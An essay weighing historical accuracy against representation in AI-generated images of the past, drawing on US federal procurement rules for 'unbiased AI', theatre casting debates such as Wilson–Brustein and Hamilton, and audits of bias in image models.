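Under the exception in the second principle, a model can draw Black Founding Fathers for a user who asks for them, perhaps for a poster in the style of the musical *Hamilton*, because the user prompted the choice. The exception does not apply when a developer secretly adds "diverse" to every request.

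A developer who openly adds a diversity instruction is a harder case. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy that principle by publishing the instruction. It might still fail the other principle, which demands historical accuracy and has no exception for disclosure.

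It is also unclear how far the order applies to images like those that prompted it. The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". That definition plausibly covers a chatbot that also generates images, but probably not a standalone image generator. The order leaves it to OMB to specify when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

### What memorandum M-26-04 asks of vendors

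OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
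- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for a second, longer set of information, which covers system prompts, content filters, bias test results, training steps that affect factual accuracy and any changes a reseller has made. Vought made this set optional, yet a hidden instruction to vary people's race would probably be in a system prompt or something like it. An agency that asked only for the minimum could buy a chatbot with such an instruction and never learn of it, unless the vendor's system card mentioned it.

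For tools that generate images or audio, agencies need only use the guidance to inform their paperwork "where practicable". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) calls this flexibility notable because the order specifically criticized images. The firm also points out that the memorandum doesn't ban any particular model and mostly requires vendors to disclose information. The memorandum exempts national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they acquire under free, open-source licences. But agencies must make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

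### How agencies have applied it

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), came on 8 May. The attached contract clause applies to "AI Systems" as well as language models, so in that respect it is broader than the memorandum. The letter's definition of generative AI includes images. By default the system must not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint, though a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. For now the letter excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

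The clause also requires contractors to test for "demographic" bias without defining the term. A model that draws every German soldier of 1943 as a white man might fail a crude test of variety even if it would pass a test of accuracy. None of the tests that Vought or the department listed uses historical images.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, wrote several drafts of its proposed clause. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply and named DEI as a forbidden dogma. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but imposed a stricter duty to "ensure" compliance.

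*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had objected that firms which only supply someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Others found "unbiased AI principles" too vague. GSA gave way on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause mostly dropped that term, along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

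The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and that formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon issued its own guidance a day later. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) describes a memo that makes compliance mandatory but gives officials templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

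The wording on history and on DEI has changed along the way:

| Date | Text | Standard of accuracy | Names DEI as a dogma |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 | Historical accuracy | Yes |
| December 2025 | OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Historical accuracy | No |
| March 2026 | GSA, first draft | Historical accuracy | Yes |
| May 2026 | Energy Department clause | "Factual, grounded, and accurate outputs" | No |
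| June 2026 | GSA, second draft | Historical accuracy | No |
| October 2026 | GSA, final clause | "Accuracy" | No |

Dropping "historical" probably has little legal effect, since accuracy includes accuracy about the past. But the final GSA clause no longer indicates that the policy began with pictures of popes and Vikings.

### Gaps in the record

One objection to this view is that the record is incomplete and that powerful people kept most of it. Mantel agreed that it has gaps. In her first Reith Lecture, quoted by Tucker (2017) in *Hilary Mantel*, she said, "Evidence is always partial," and added that history is "the record of what's left on the record". Landowners, churches and courts wrote down what they needed to know, so servants, women and migrants often appear only when they cost someone money or broke a law. A model that draws only well-documented people will repeat those omissions.

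The objection is strongest for a medieval market or a ship's crew. It is much weaker for the Senate, which kept a list of its members, or for groups excluded by written law. Where evidence is missing, a guess must still fit the context and not contradict the evidence that exists. Under the order's truth-seeking principle, models should acknowledge uncertainty. A chatbot can do so in a sentence next to the picture, but the picture itself still has to show a particular face.

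### Roman Britain and a past whiter than it was

People who think the historical record should decide sometimes mistake the familiar image of a period for the period itself. KQED's *A Cartoon's Black Star Prompts A Fight* describes the best-known example, a BBC cartoon for schools in which a high-ranking Roman soldier helping to build Hadrian's Wall is a Black man. The cartoon set off a furious argument online in the summer of 2017.

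The Cambridge classicist Mary Beard called the portrayal "pretty accurate". According to History News Network's *Mary Beard 'aggressively' trolled over ethnic diversity in Roman Britain*, she saw a loose model for the character in Quintus Lollius Urbicus, who came from present-day Algeria and rose to govern the province. Days of abuse followed. The statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb also attacked her, arguing that geneticists had found very little sub-Saharan DNA in the native British population, according to IBTimes UK's *Mary Beard says she faced abuse from alt-right after challenging Alex Jones*.

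Neither argument settles what the cartoon should have shown. Low levels of African ancestry today suggest that few Africans left descendants in Britain, but a soldier could serve there for years and leave none. Massimo Pigliucci, in IAI's *Beard vs Taleb*, used the row to warn against scientism, or excessive faith in scientific methods. On the other side, Urbicus's career shows that a North African could govern the province, but not that such a man was Black, because the inscriptions about him give his home and career but not his complexion. Romans cared less about skin colour than people in the modern dispute do. An article in The Conversation defending the idea of a multi-ethnic Roman Britain opens with the poet Catullus, who told Julius Caesar that he didn't much care whether he was "a white or a black man".

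Under Mantel's rule, the cartoon was a permissible guess because it contradicted no known fact. A child who took the family as typical would probably have been wrong, though, since most people in the province were native Britons. Beard complained of her critics' "desire for certainty", but people on her side can also be too certain. In Prospect's *Roman Britain, Mary Beard and the battle for control of the past*, she remembers discussing a reconstruction of the "black Beachy Head Woman", a Roman-era skeleton from Sussex, at a country fete. In December 2025, scientists reported DNA evidence that the woman's ancestry was local to Britain.

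The numbers are firmer for later periods. The Conversation's *Great Expectations* defends the casting of a Black actor as Dickens's lawyer Jaggers by pointing out that at least 5,000 Black people lived in Georgian London. That is roughly one person in 200, since the city had about a million inhabitants in 1801. An all-white crowd scene of any size would be less accurate than one with a few Black Londoners, while a crowd that was half Black would be far less accurate than either. Even the German army of 1943 had units of Indian and Central Asian recruits, many of them former prisoners of war. These cases correct a false idea of what the record contains, but they are consistent with the view that the record should decide, as long as those who hold it accept surprising evidence.

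A related complaint is that people enforce accuracy selectively. Smithsonian Magazine lists Hollywood films that made the past look whiter than it was, such as *The Conqueror* (1956), with John Wayne as Genghis Khan. It also reports Telegraph critic Anita Singh's argument that other Tudor dramas had taken comparable liberties without provoking the anger that met Jodie Turner-Smith, a Black actress, as Anne Boleyn. The complaint is fair to make about many viewers, but not about Mantel, who attacked *The Tudors* at length. It also doesn't refute the view that the historical record should decide, since the remedy for selective enforcement is to apply the same standard to every film, including *The Conqueror*.

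### The politics of the order

The selectivity charge is harder to answer for Executive Order 14319. Both of its examples about images involve harm to white people or white historical figures. It does not mention a model that draws a Black man from history as white. Its definition of DEI lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" alongside concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism.

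That list conflicts with the view's best argument. People who object to racially mixed senators often do so because such pictures conceal how thoroughly the United States shut people out, and "systemic racism" is one of the usual names for that exclusion. The order treats the false picture and a common explanation of what it hides as parts of the same distortion. Calling both bias while leaving out pictures that whiten the past is a political choice.

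A defender can reply that the operative rules are more even-handed than the preamble. "Historical accuracy" applies to an image that whitens Gillespie as much as to one that shows a Black pope, and a truthful model's output would have to show that the Senate excluded women. The later removal of DEI by name from OMB's memorandum and GSA's clause makes this reading easier to defend. But someone still has to decide what counts as an "ideological judgment", and for government contracts the decision belongs to an agency whose head answers to the president.

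One can accept that the historical record should decide and still reject the order. A developer could instead leave disputed cases to historians, publish the sources behind its defaults and correct errors in both directions. That would remove much of the partisan objection, though the historians would still have to decide how to depict Urbicus.

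## The view that scenes of the past may be cast for representation

Theatre audiences have long accepted actors who don't match their characters. Hamlet is a Danish student, but he speaks English verse, and the actor playing him is often nearly 40. In Shakespeare's lifetime, boys played Juliet and Cleopatra. People who defend casting for representation ask why race should be the one mismatch that audiences can't overlook. They would allow some of the same freedom in AI-generated images of the past.

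Supporters of this view argue mainly from fairness. Shakespeare, Austen, Dickens and the Tudors account for much of the work on British and American stages and screens, and history books need pictures of the past. If everyone in those scenes must match the historical record, actors of colour lose most of the great classical parts, and many children rarely see anyone who looks like them in a story set before their grandparents' time.

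The philosopher Abell (2022) distinguishes two moral reasons for casting more widely, which are that it gives actors more equal chances of work and that it makes the people on stage and screen more like the society watching them. Only the second applies to generated pictures. Abell also sets out the artistic case against the practice. If realism always makes a work better, then casting that reduces realism always makes the work worse in that respect, even when the casting is morally right.

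### Four kinds of non-traditional casting

American theatre professionals worked out the practice in detail in the 1980s. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, completed a four-year study of casting in 1986, but accounts of its main figure differ. Davis (2024), in *I saw a terrific white play last night*, reports that 90% of professional productions had all-white casts, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Casting Call for Minorities* reports that over 90% of the actors hired were white. Both figures describe a profession largely closed to actors who were not white.

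That year, campaigners founded the Non-Traditional Casting Project, and about 500 theatre professionals met on Broadway for a national symposium. The Los Angeles Times' *NON-TRADITIONAL CASTING EXPLORED AT SYMPOSIUM* gives Equity's definition, which limits the practice to roles where race, ethnicity or sex is "not germane to character or play development". This condition excludes some parts. Thomas Hall, who managed the Old Globe Theatre in San Diego, said that a theatre would not cast a Black actor as a white racist. The condition arguably also excludes the roles of a German soldier in 1943 and a US senator in 1850, because racial exclusion was integral to the army and the Senate at those times.

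*Inclusive Casting Debunked* (Stamatiou, 2020) gives the project's definitions of four kinds of casting. The Los Angeles Times' *Casting Across the Color Line* credits the list to Equity and matches the four kinds with productions of the time. Orson Welles's *Macbeth* is an older example of cross-cultural casting.

| Kind | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind | The best actor gets the part, whatever race the script states or implies | Whoopi Goldberg as a white man's wife in *A Christmas Carol* (1977) |
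| Societal | Actors play roles that people like them hold in real life | Damon Bryant, a Black Latino actor, as a swindled customer in *Glengarry Glen Ross* |
| Conceptual | The actor's identity makes a point | A Black Judas among a white Jesus and apostles in *Jesus Christ Superstar* |
| Cross-cultural | The whole play moves to another culture | Welles's *Macbeth* (1936), set in the Caribbean with an all-Black cast |

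Societal casting hardly conflicts with the historical record, since it only corrects casts that are whiter than the society they depict. Conceptual casting works only if the audience notices the actor's race, which colour-blind casting asks them to ignore. Drawing attention to race can also cause offence, as it did among many Black directors and actors when a Black actor was cast as Judas.

Theatres have cast actors of different races even as members of a real historical group. *Kingdom Come*, a play about Scandinavian homesteaders in the Midwest, first toured Wisconsin and the surrounding region, often to audiences whose grandparents had lived that life. For a 1985 staging in Berkeley, the director cast Black, Asian American, Hispanic and white actors as the farmers, according to American Theatre's *casting across cultures* (1985). It's hard to imagine that anyone left with a false belief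 about who settled the prairie, because the audience knew they were watching actors from 1980s California.

### From colour-blind to colour-conscious casting

Joseph Papp, who ran the New York Shakespeare Festival, coined the term "colour-blind casting" in the 1950s. Stamatiou counts 77 Shakespeare productions between 1956 and 1991 in which Papp cast Black actors in historically white roles. The idea appealed to liberal audiences because it treated race as irrelevant to talent.

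Ayanna Thompson, the Shakespeare scholar who edited the essay collection *Colorblind Shakespeare* (2006), argues that audiences aren't colour-blind. ASU News' *Professor examines Bard's work through colorblind lens* gives two of her examples. In 1991 a woman heckled Clarence Smith, a Black actor playing the King of France in *King Lear*, and later said she thought the casting was a disgrace. When Denzel Washington played Brutus on Broadway, the audience gasped as he kissed the white actress playing his wife. But when Claire Benedict, a Black understudy, replaced a white actress as Cleopatra one night in 1992, critics paid no special attention, according to Davis.

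Actors have also complained about colour-blind casting. *You Want to Sort That Out*, an article in a Shakespeare journal, describes its essential contradiction as a company inviting a Black actor in and then pretending the actor isn't Black. The playwright August Wilson rejected the practice altogether.

Ignoring race in casting can accidentally produce an offensive picture. The Los Angeles Times describes a children's production of *Rumpelstiltskin* in San Diego whose only Black actor played the villain. The theatre had cast the part colour-blind, but one spectator saw a white "good" cast threatened by a single Black "evil" character and wrote to the newspaper.

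In colour-conscious casting, the director tries to avoid such accidents by choosing actors with regard to race, so that the choice carries meaning in the production. Michigan Public (2021) reported that colour-blind casting of Shakespeare was giving way in many quarters to calls for colour-conscious casting. Thompson regards non-traditional casting as a set of competing practices, so the two approaches often coexist.

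The casting in Armando Iannucci's film *The Personal History of David Copperfield* (2019) is close to purely colour-blind. Dev Patel, a British actor of Indian descent, plays Dickens's hero, and Nikki Amuka-Bird, who is Black, plays the mother of a white Steerforth. Nobody in the story remarks on this. The film opens with David telling his life story to an audience in a theatre, so viewers learn almost at once that they are watching a performance.

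In *Bridgerton*, the Netflix romance that began in 2020 and is set in Regency London, there are Black dukes because George III's marriage to a Black queen opened the aristocracy to people of colour. The show's creator, Chris Van Dusen, described the casting as colour-conscious for that reason. Backstage's *What Are Colorblind and Color-Conscious Casting?* says that a colour-blind production generally doesn't address the effect of race within the story. *Bridgerton* does address it, though briefly. It also partly answers Hilary Mantel's complaint about *The Tudors*, that changing one fact makes others impossible, because the writers changed a fact openly and followed up at least some of the consequences.

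The case for such casting is weaker for a generated picture than for either drama. When Patel plays Copperfield, viewers can attribute his skin colour to the actor rather than the character. A generated figure has no actor, so viewers can attribute its appearance only to the character. A single picture also has no room for a scene explaining how the aristocracy came to be mixed.

### Helen of Troy in 2026

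The most recent large dispute was over the casting of Helen of Troy, who may never have existed, in Christopher Nolan's film of *The Odyssey*. The film, which premiered in London in July 2026, has Lupita Nyong'o, whose parents are Kenyan, in the role. Raw Story's *Christopher Nolan couldn't care less about MAGA fury over film 'The Odyssey'* (2026) describes anger among Donald Trump's supporters. Elon Musk, who had also attacked Gemini's pictures in 2024, was one of the loudest critics, according to Jezebel's *Everyone Who Said Lupita Nyong'o Can't Play Helen of Troy*. Radhakrishnan's *Why Christopher Nolan's 'The Odyssey' is facing backlash over Lupita Nyong'o's casting* explains that the argument was partly about historical accuracy.

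Nolan called the backlash irrelevant. In Correio Popular's *Nolan rebate críticas sobre elenco de 'A Odisseia'* (2026), he replied that this is simply how adaptation works. Emily Wilson, who has translated Homer's poem into English, defended both the casting of Helen and the film's modern dialogue, according to SuperHeroHype's *The Odyssey's Helen Casting & Tom Holland's 'Dad' Line Get Expert Defense* (2026). The most common defence was "It's a myth!", as Scott (2026) put it in *People Are Mad About The Odyssey, But It's Not Bothering Me*.

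That defence works against a charge of historical error. Helen is a figure of myth, born from an egg in one version, and there is no record of her complexion to contradict. Homer does call her "white-armed", but he also uses the phrase for the goddess Hera and other high-born women. Matt Damon, who plays Odysseus, is not an obvious match for a Bronze Age Greek either. The critics were defending a text and a long tradition of European painting, and a film-maker is free to depart from both.

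The defence has limits, since the myth takes place in a real region with real ships and armour. A documentary about Mycenaean Greece could not use the same defence. For an image model, "Helen of Troy" and "a Mycenaean noblewoman" are different requests, even though the two women might wear the same dress. Helen comes from a poem, so the model is free to choose how she looks, but Mycenaean noblewomen were a real group whose members archaeologists have studied.

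*Lupita Nyong'o earns acclaim after 'The Odyssey' casting backlash* (Adesina, 2026) reports widespread praise for Nyong'o's performance. This suggests that many viewers adjusted to the casting, though it doesn't settle the argument about accuracy.

### A Victorian doctor, Hamlet and a Founding Father

The four kinds of casting give different answers for different requests.

The prompt "a Victorian doctor" suits societal casting. Nearly all Victorian doctors in Britain were white men, but Elizabeth Garrett Anderson qualified in 1865, and James Africanus Horton, who was born in Sierra Leone, qualified in Edinburgh in 1859 and served as a British army doctor. A model that occasionally drew a doctor like one of them would be showing people who existed, but drawing women half the time would greatly overstate their number, since the 1881 census counted only 25 women doctors in England and Wales.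 If the user wants an illustration for a ghost story, the case for colour-blind casting is stronger, because the doctor is an invented character.

"Hamlet" allows the most freedom. The prince is fictional, theatres have cast him in many ways, and by 1990 The Christian Science Monitor was using a Black Hamlet as its standard example of non-traditional casting. When Paapa Essiedu played the part for the Royal Shakespeare Company in 2016, the production took its look from West Africa, so it was also cross-cultural. An image model could draw a Black Hamlet in a Danish castle without misleading anyone, but moving the castle to Ghana would change far more than the user left unspecified.

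Only conceptual casting can justify showing a Founding Father as Black or female. Societal casting doesn't support it because the founders were white men, and their race was germane to a constitution that protected slavery. A director can still cast against the record to say something about the country, as *Hamilton* does, but someone has to be making that point. A user who asks for such a picture supplies the point. When a model casts the founders this way in response to an ordinary request, no one has decided what the casting means, so the picture is simply inaccurate.

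### Who appears when nobody intervenes

Playwrights leave race unspecified too. In 1998 Alan Eisenberg of Actors' Equity coined the phrase "white-understood" for the unwritten rule that a character is white unless the script says otherwise. HowlRound's *Who's Afraid of Virginia vs Loving* describes how directors follow this rule when casting. A script that doesn't mention race is like an underspecified prompt, and supporters of this view argue that image models supply the missing detail in much the same way.

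The first well-known audits appeared in 2023 and tested models that are now several generations old. Federico Bianchi and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations, and found that the images amplified stereotypes about race and sex. *Stable Bias*, by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, covered about 150 occupations and found that white people and men dominated the images.

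AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested the later Stable Diffusion XL on a much larger scale. Of 10,000 pictures of "a person", 47% showed white people, 33% Black people and only 3% Asian people. When they named a job, the results followed its status, with doctors and professors mostly white men, and cleaners and security guards mostly Black. No picture of "a terrorist" showed a white person. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, combined many pictures from the same model into one composite portrait for each of 40 roles, and only six looked like women. But a composite exaggerates the skew, because it shows the most typical face and hides any minority.

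*Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with the US workforce. Women hold 48% of science jobs but made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version. In the worst case, women were 82% of real social workers but only 22% of those in the pictures. The share of men in all the pictures rose from 77% in the oldest version to 81% in the third, then fell to 70% in the newest. These gaps matter for the argument because a model that shows so few women scientists is inaccurate as well as lacking in variety.

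Commercial models have strong defaults of their own. In January 2026 Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 photorealistic pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four near-synonyms for a person. Software classified 96.4% of the people as white. The two models differed sharply on gender:

| Request | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
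|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

None of the 1,600 people that Google's model drew was classified as Black, two years after the company paused Gemini for drawing too wide a racial range. But the classifier is crude. Balestrio measured noticeably darker skin in Google's pictures than in OpenAI's, so "white" may cover people whom a human viewer would describe differently. The study also used both models through developer interfaces, whose hidden instructions may differ from those in a consumer app, and OpenAI has since released newer image models.

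The wording of a request can shift the default even when it adds nothing about an individual. German has masculine job titles that can refer to everyone and a longer form that names both women and men. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) found that the longer form reduced the excess of men in pictures of technical jobs but did not remove it.

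All of these audits used requests about the present. They show that models reduce the range of people shown as today's doctors and scientists, but it is an extrapolation to say that the models do the same in scenes of medieval markets or Victorian streets.

### Whether such pictures change what viewers believe

A skewed picture matters more if it changes what people think. AlDahoul and colleagues tested this with preregistered experiments, publishing their plan before collecting data. Participants in the United States saw six AI-generated pictures of people in one job, answered questions about each, and then estimated the make-up of the real profession. A separate group gave estimates without seeing any pictures.

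People who saw six pictures of male accountants, mathematicians or tailors gave higher estimates of the share of men in that profession than the comparison group, and people who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Seeing six people of six different races lowered estimates of how many chefs, dietitians or journalists were white, but seeing six white people had no significant effect, possibly because participants already pictured those professions as white. Whether the pictures were credited to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

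In a later experiment, reported in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated real job candidates, then saw other profiles with either real faces or highly attractive AI-generated ones. Seeing the AI-generated faces lowered their evaluations of identical real candidates. The study concerns looks, not race, but it supports the general claim that generated faces affect how people judge real ones.

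These results are evidence of short-term effects. AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants for estimates straight after showing them the pictures, so the experiments didn't test whether a belief lasts until the next day.

A harder problem for anyone who uses this research to defend mixed casts in historical scenes is that the experimenters counted a lower estimate of the white share as a reduction in bias, whether or not it was closer to the truth. If six pictures can make people think a profession is less white than they had thought, six pictures of a racially mixed Senate in 1850 could presumably do the same for the Senate. The evidence that stereotyped pictures do harm is therefore also evidence that pictures showing a falsely wide range of people do harm. It supports showing a wider range only where that range is closer to the truth, or where viewers don't take the picture as information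 about a real group.

### A rule with no director

The main objection to this view is that a production is a single, deliberate work. Iannucci chose Patel, watched him in rehearsal and gave viewers two hours to get used to the convention. A developer who tells a model to vary the people it draws sets one rule for millions of requests, with no director to review the results before users see them.

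A model that assigns race at random can repeat the *Rumpelstiltskin* accident. Suppose it draws five people, one of them a thief, and gives each a one-in-six chance of being Black. The thief will be the only Black person in 1/6 × (5/6)⁴ of the pictures, or about 8%. A director who noticed the problem could recast the part, but a random rule would keep producing it at the same rate.

The same rule also affects different models differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) added instructions about diversity to requests for pictures of people at work. Google's Imagen 4 then produced a much wider range of people, DALL·E 3's results changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, so that everyone looked alike.

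The best reply is that a model without the developer's instruction has no director either, and its training data still determines who appears in every scene. Balestrio's figures show how uniform the result can be. Theatres faced the same choice when they dropped the "white-understood" rule, and some set a standing policy instead of deciding case by case. Milwaukee Repertory Theater adopted colour-blind casting for the whole company, and its managing director told the 1986 symposium that subscriptions had since risen. The lack of a director is therefore a reason to write a careful rule, and Equity's condition that race must not be germane is a good starting point.

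Under such a rule, a model could vary the people in fairy tales, myths and invented stories, and in historical crowds that were mixed. It would not vary the members of a group that excluded people by race or sex. It would use conceptual or cross-cultural casting only when the user asked for it, since the user is then acting as the director. This version of the view would rule out Gemini's images of soldiers and senators, and most of the view's supporters from the theatre would probably not object.

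Viewers still may not know the convention. The person who typed "Hamlet" knows that the picture shows a character from a play, but someone who later finds it without its caption may not.

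## The view that changing faces alone serves neither goal

People who want depictions to follow the historical record and people who want freer casting both tend to treat accuracy and representation as conflicting goals. Other critics think a system that changes only the faces fails at both.

In June 1776 Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence in rented rooms in Philadelphia, where he had brought Robert Hemings, an enslaved boy of about 14, to wait on him. If a user asks for this scene, a model instructed to diversify the people it depicts might draw Jefferson as a Black man, alone at his desk. That picture would get Jefferson's race wrong and leave out Hemings, the Black person who was in the house.

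The case against pictures that change only the faces draws on two disputes about theater. The playwright August Wilson argued that putting Black actors into white plays does little for Black people, and the historian Lyra Monteiro argued that it can also hide Black history.

### August Wilson's case for Black theatres

Wilson gave the keynote speech at a conference of American theatre companies in Princeton on 26 June 1996. Much of the argument in the published text, *The Ground on Which I Stand* (Wilson, 2016), is about money. Only one of the 66 theatres in the League of Resident Theatres, an association of non-profit companies, was Black. According to American Theatre, foundations were then paying the league's members to stage more diverse work and cast actors of colour in traditionally white roles.

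Wilson said, "We do not need colorblind casting," and thought the grants for it should fund Black theatres instead. A casting grant gave a Black actor a part, but a Black theatre would also have developed playwrights and employed electricians, carpenters and ushers.

He also objected to the plays themselves. He saw *Death of a Salesman* as a study of the human condition through the details of white culture. An all-Black production, he argued, would turn its actors into mimics and deny them the chance to explore their own history.

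Wilson attacked only one critic by name, Robert Brustein, who ran the American Repertory Theatre in Massachusetts and reviewed plays for The New Republic. Brustein called the speech "the language of self-segregation" in a reply that American Theatre printed along with Wilson's response. He asked whether Morgan Freeman would have to give up Othello, and whether Black actors could now play only Black roles written by Black writers. He also pointed out that mainstream theatres had launched all of Wilson's plays, which went on to Broadway and won two Pulitzer Prizes. He thought the best work by minority playwrights told stories that included everyone.

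Wilson answered that nobody excludes Chekhov from Western theatre for writing about Russians. He added that giving Black actors roles not written for them doesn't change a theatre's purpose. The actors come and go, he said, and "our visitor pass expires".

Wilson and Brustein met at Town Hall in New York on 27 January 1997, with the playwright and actress Anna Deavere Smith as moderator. According to Simonson's *Wilson v. Brustein*, someone asked whether Black actors could do Chekhov. Wilson said he much preferred that they perform work from their own tradition, because colour-blind casting "denies the person on stage his own identity". Brustein replied that the aim was to find the best actor for a role, whatever their race. He had already fought Samuel Beckett's estate to put Black actors in *Endgame*, according to Playbill's *The Big Event*.

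Brustein also challenged Wilson to give a Black theatre one of his premieres. Wilson said he was a playwright, not a producer, and asked what Black theatres there were. The Los Angeles Times' *Elevating the Debate Over Cultural Power* found little movement towards common ground, although both men regretted the lack of money for Black theatres and opposed the foundations' incentives.

Brustein had the stronger argument about actors. A rule that Black actors should play only Black characters would have denied many of them their best roles. It also left Wilson with a poor answer when an actor with a Black father and a Jewish mother asked where someone of that background fitted in. Wilson said that anyone who identified as Black should not play anyone else. His widow, Constanza Romero, later described a milder position to American Theatre, saying he objected less to Black actors doing Shakespeare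 than to their having no theatres of their own. According to Salon (1997), the scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. disputed even the claim that they had no theatres, pointing to the profitable touring shows of the "Chitlin Circuit" as a genuine Black theatre.

Wilson's point about institutions applies to image models, though Brustein's argument about actors does not. A theatre could cast Black actors in every role and still put on the same plays. Similarly, a model could draw Black founders, Black popes and Black Tudors without showing any event from Black history.

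### *Hamilton* and the people it leaves out

Wilson was concerned with who controls the stage, not whether a play is accurate. The historical part of the argument comes from the dispute over *Hamilton*, Lin-Manuel Miranda's 2015 musical, mostly in rap, about the life of Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary.

Miranda cast the musical *Hamilton* with race in mind. In *Who tells your story?*, a defence of the show published by the National Council on Public History, the historian Ellen Noonan notes that an early casting call asked for "non-white" actors in the principal roles. Black actors played Washington, Jefferson, Madison and Burr, and Miranda, whose family is Puerto Rican, played Hamilton. He had read Ron Chernow's biography of Hamilton and saw him as a poor outsider who rose through his writing, as many rappers had. Noonan argues that the casting puts people of colour at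 the centre of a story that had excluded them, and makes them its narrators.

Some of the cast felt this. Daveed Diggs, who played Jefferson, said he left the show "with a sense of ownership over American history", according to PolitiFact's *Fact checking Hamilton musical*. A programme also brought the show to 20,000 low-income students in New York who could not have afforded Broadway prices.

Monteiro, then at Rutgers University, published her criticism in The Public Historian in February 2016. She pointed out that, despite its many Black and brown performers, the musical has no enslaved or free characters of colour, apart from a brief appearance by Sally Hemings, whom Jefferson enslaved. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Hamilton' and history* (2016) gives her most concrete example. The musical celebrates Hercules Mulligan, a tailor who spied on the British, but omits Cato, the enslaved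 man who spied alongside him. It also never mentions that the Schuylers, Hamilton's in-laws, owned slaves.

She objects that the casting makes these gaps hard to see. Annette Gordon-Reed, the Harvard historian of the Hemings family, explains why in the National Council on Public History's *Hamilton: The Musical*. Viewers don't notice the lack of Black characters because the stage is full of Black people. Gordon-Reed suggests imagining the same script with white actors, and asks whether its rosy picture of the founders would then grate. She also points out that the audience has to notice the actors are Black to get the message that the founding belongs to everyone, but not so much that they wince when the Schuyler sisters, in an age of slavery, sing about how lucky they are to be alive.

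Chernow, who advised on the show, said these criticisms rested on "an enormous misunderstanding". He argued that the story takes place among an entirely white political elite, and that the casting brings other people into that story. That explains the cabinet scenes, but not why Mulligan is in the show and Cato isn't. Noonan replied that Miranda had set out to write about one man, and that a commercial hit would make musicals about other subjects possible. Miranda had written a rap battle about slavery, but he cut it because it brought the show to a halt.

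Monteiro answered her critics in the National Council on Public History's *It's not "just a musical"*. She wrote that she was asking what effect the story has, not checking its facts. In her view, helping people of colour feel closer to the founding makes it harder for them to see the inequalities it left behind. She also said that she loved the show, as did Gordon-Reed.

One of the best replies was a reader's comment on Gordon-Reed's post. The reader had moved from India to Charlottesville, Jefferson's home town, as a child, and felt she could claim the founding without approving of everything the founders did. She also asked how, if Miranda had added Black soldiers to a cast like this, the audience would have told them apart from the white ones.

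That question counts against the show as much as for it, because once an actor's race no longer indicates the character's, a production has no easy way to show who was really Black. These replies interpret *Hamilton* but give no evidence of what audiences believed after seeing it, so Monteiro's claim about its effect remains plausible but untested.

### Gemini's critics outside the accuracy camp

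A generated image of a Black Founding Father has the faults Monteiro found in *Hamilton* and few of its merits. No performer gains a sense of ownership, and without a score, viewers have no sign that anyone is reclaiming the history. Images of Asian soldiers in the German army of 1943, like those Gemini generated, are worse. They mislead anyone who wants to know who served, and they don't provide the representation wanted by people who hoped to see more Asian people in history books.

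The law professors Jacobi and Sag (2024), in *We are the AI Problem*, call this "the Black Nazi Problem". They distinguish pictures that are merely incongruous, such as female Indian popes, from outrageous ones that show minorities "as their own historical oppressors". They blame overzealous developers for the pictures but criticize the skewed training data just as strongly.

In Sag's summary of the essay, Jacobi and Sag trace the problem to four causes:

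- the biases of past centuries, which are embedded in the training data
- inequality in society today
- the difficulty of wanting both historical accuracy and a more diverse picture of the world
- the tendency of AI systems to gravitate towards statistical averages, which may not keep up with changing values

They conclude that the fault is more social than technical, so a better filter wouldn't remove it. They disagree with Monteiro's argument on one point, describing diversity and accuracy as inherently conflicting goals. The two goals don't conflict in the scene with Jefferson and Hemings.

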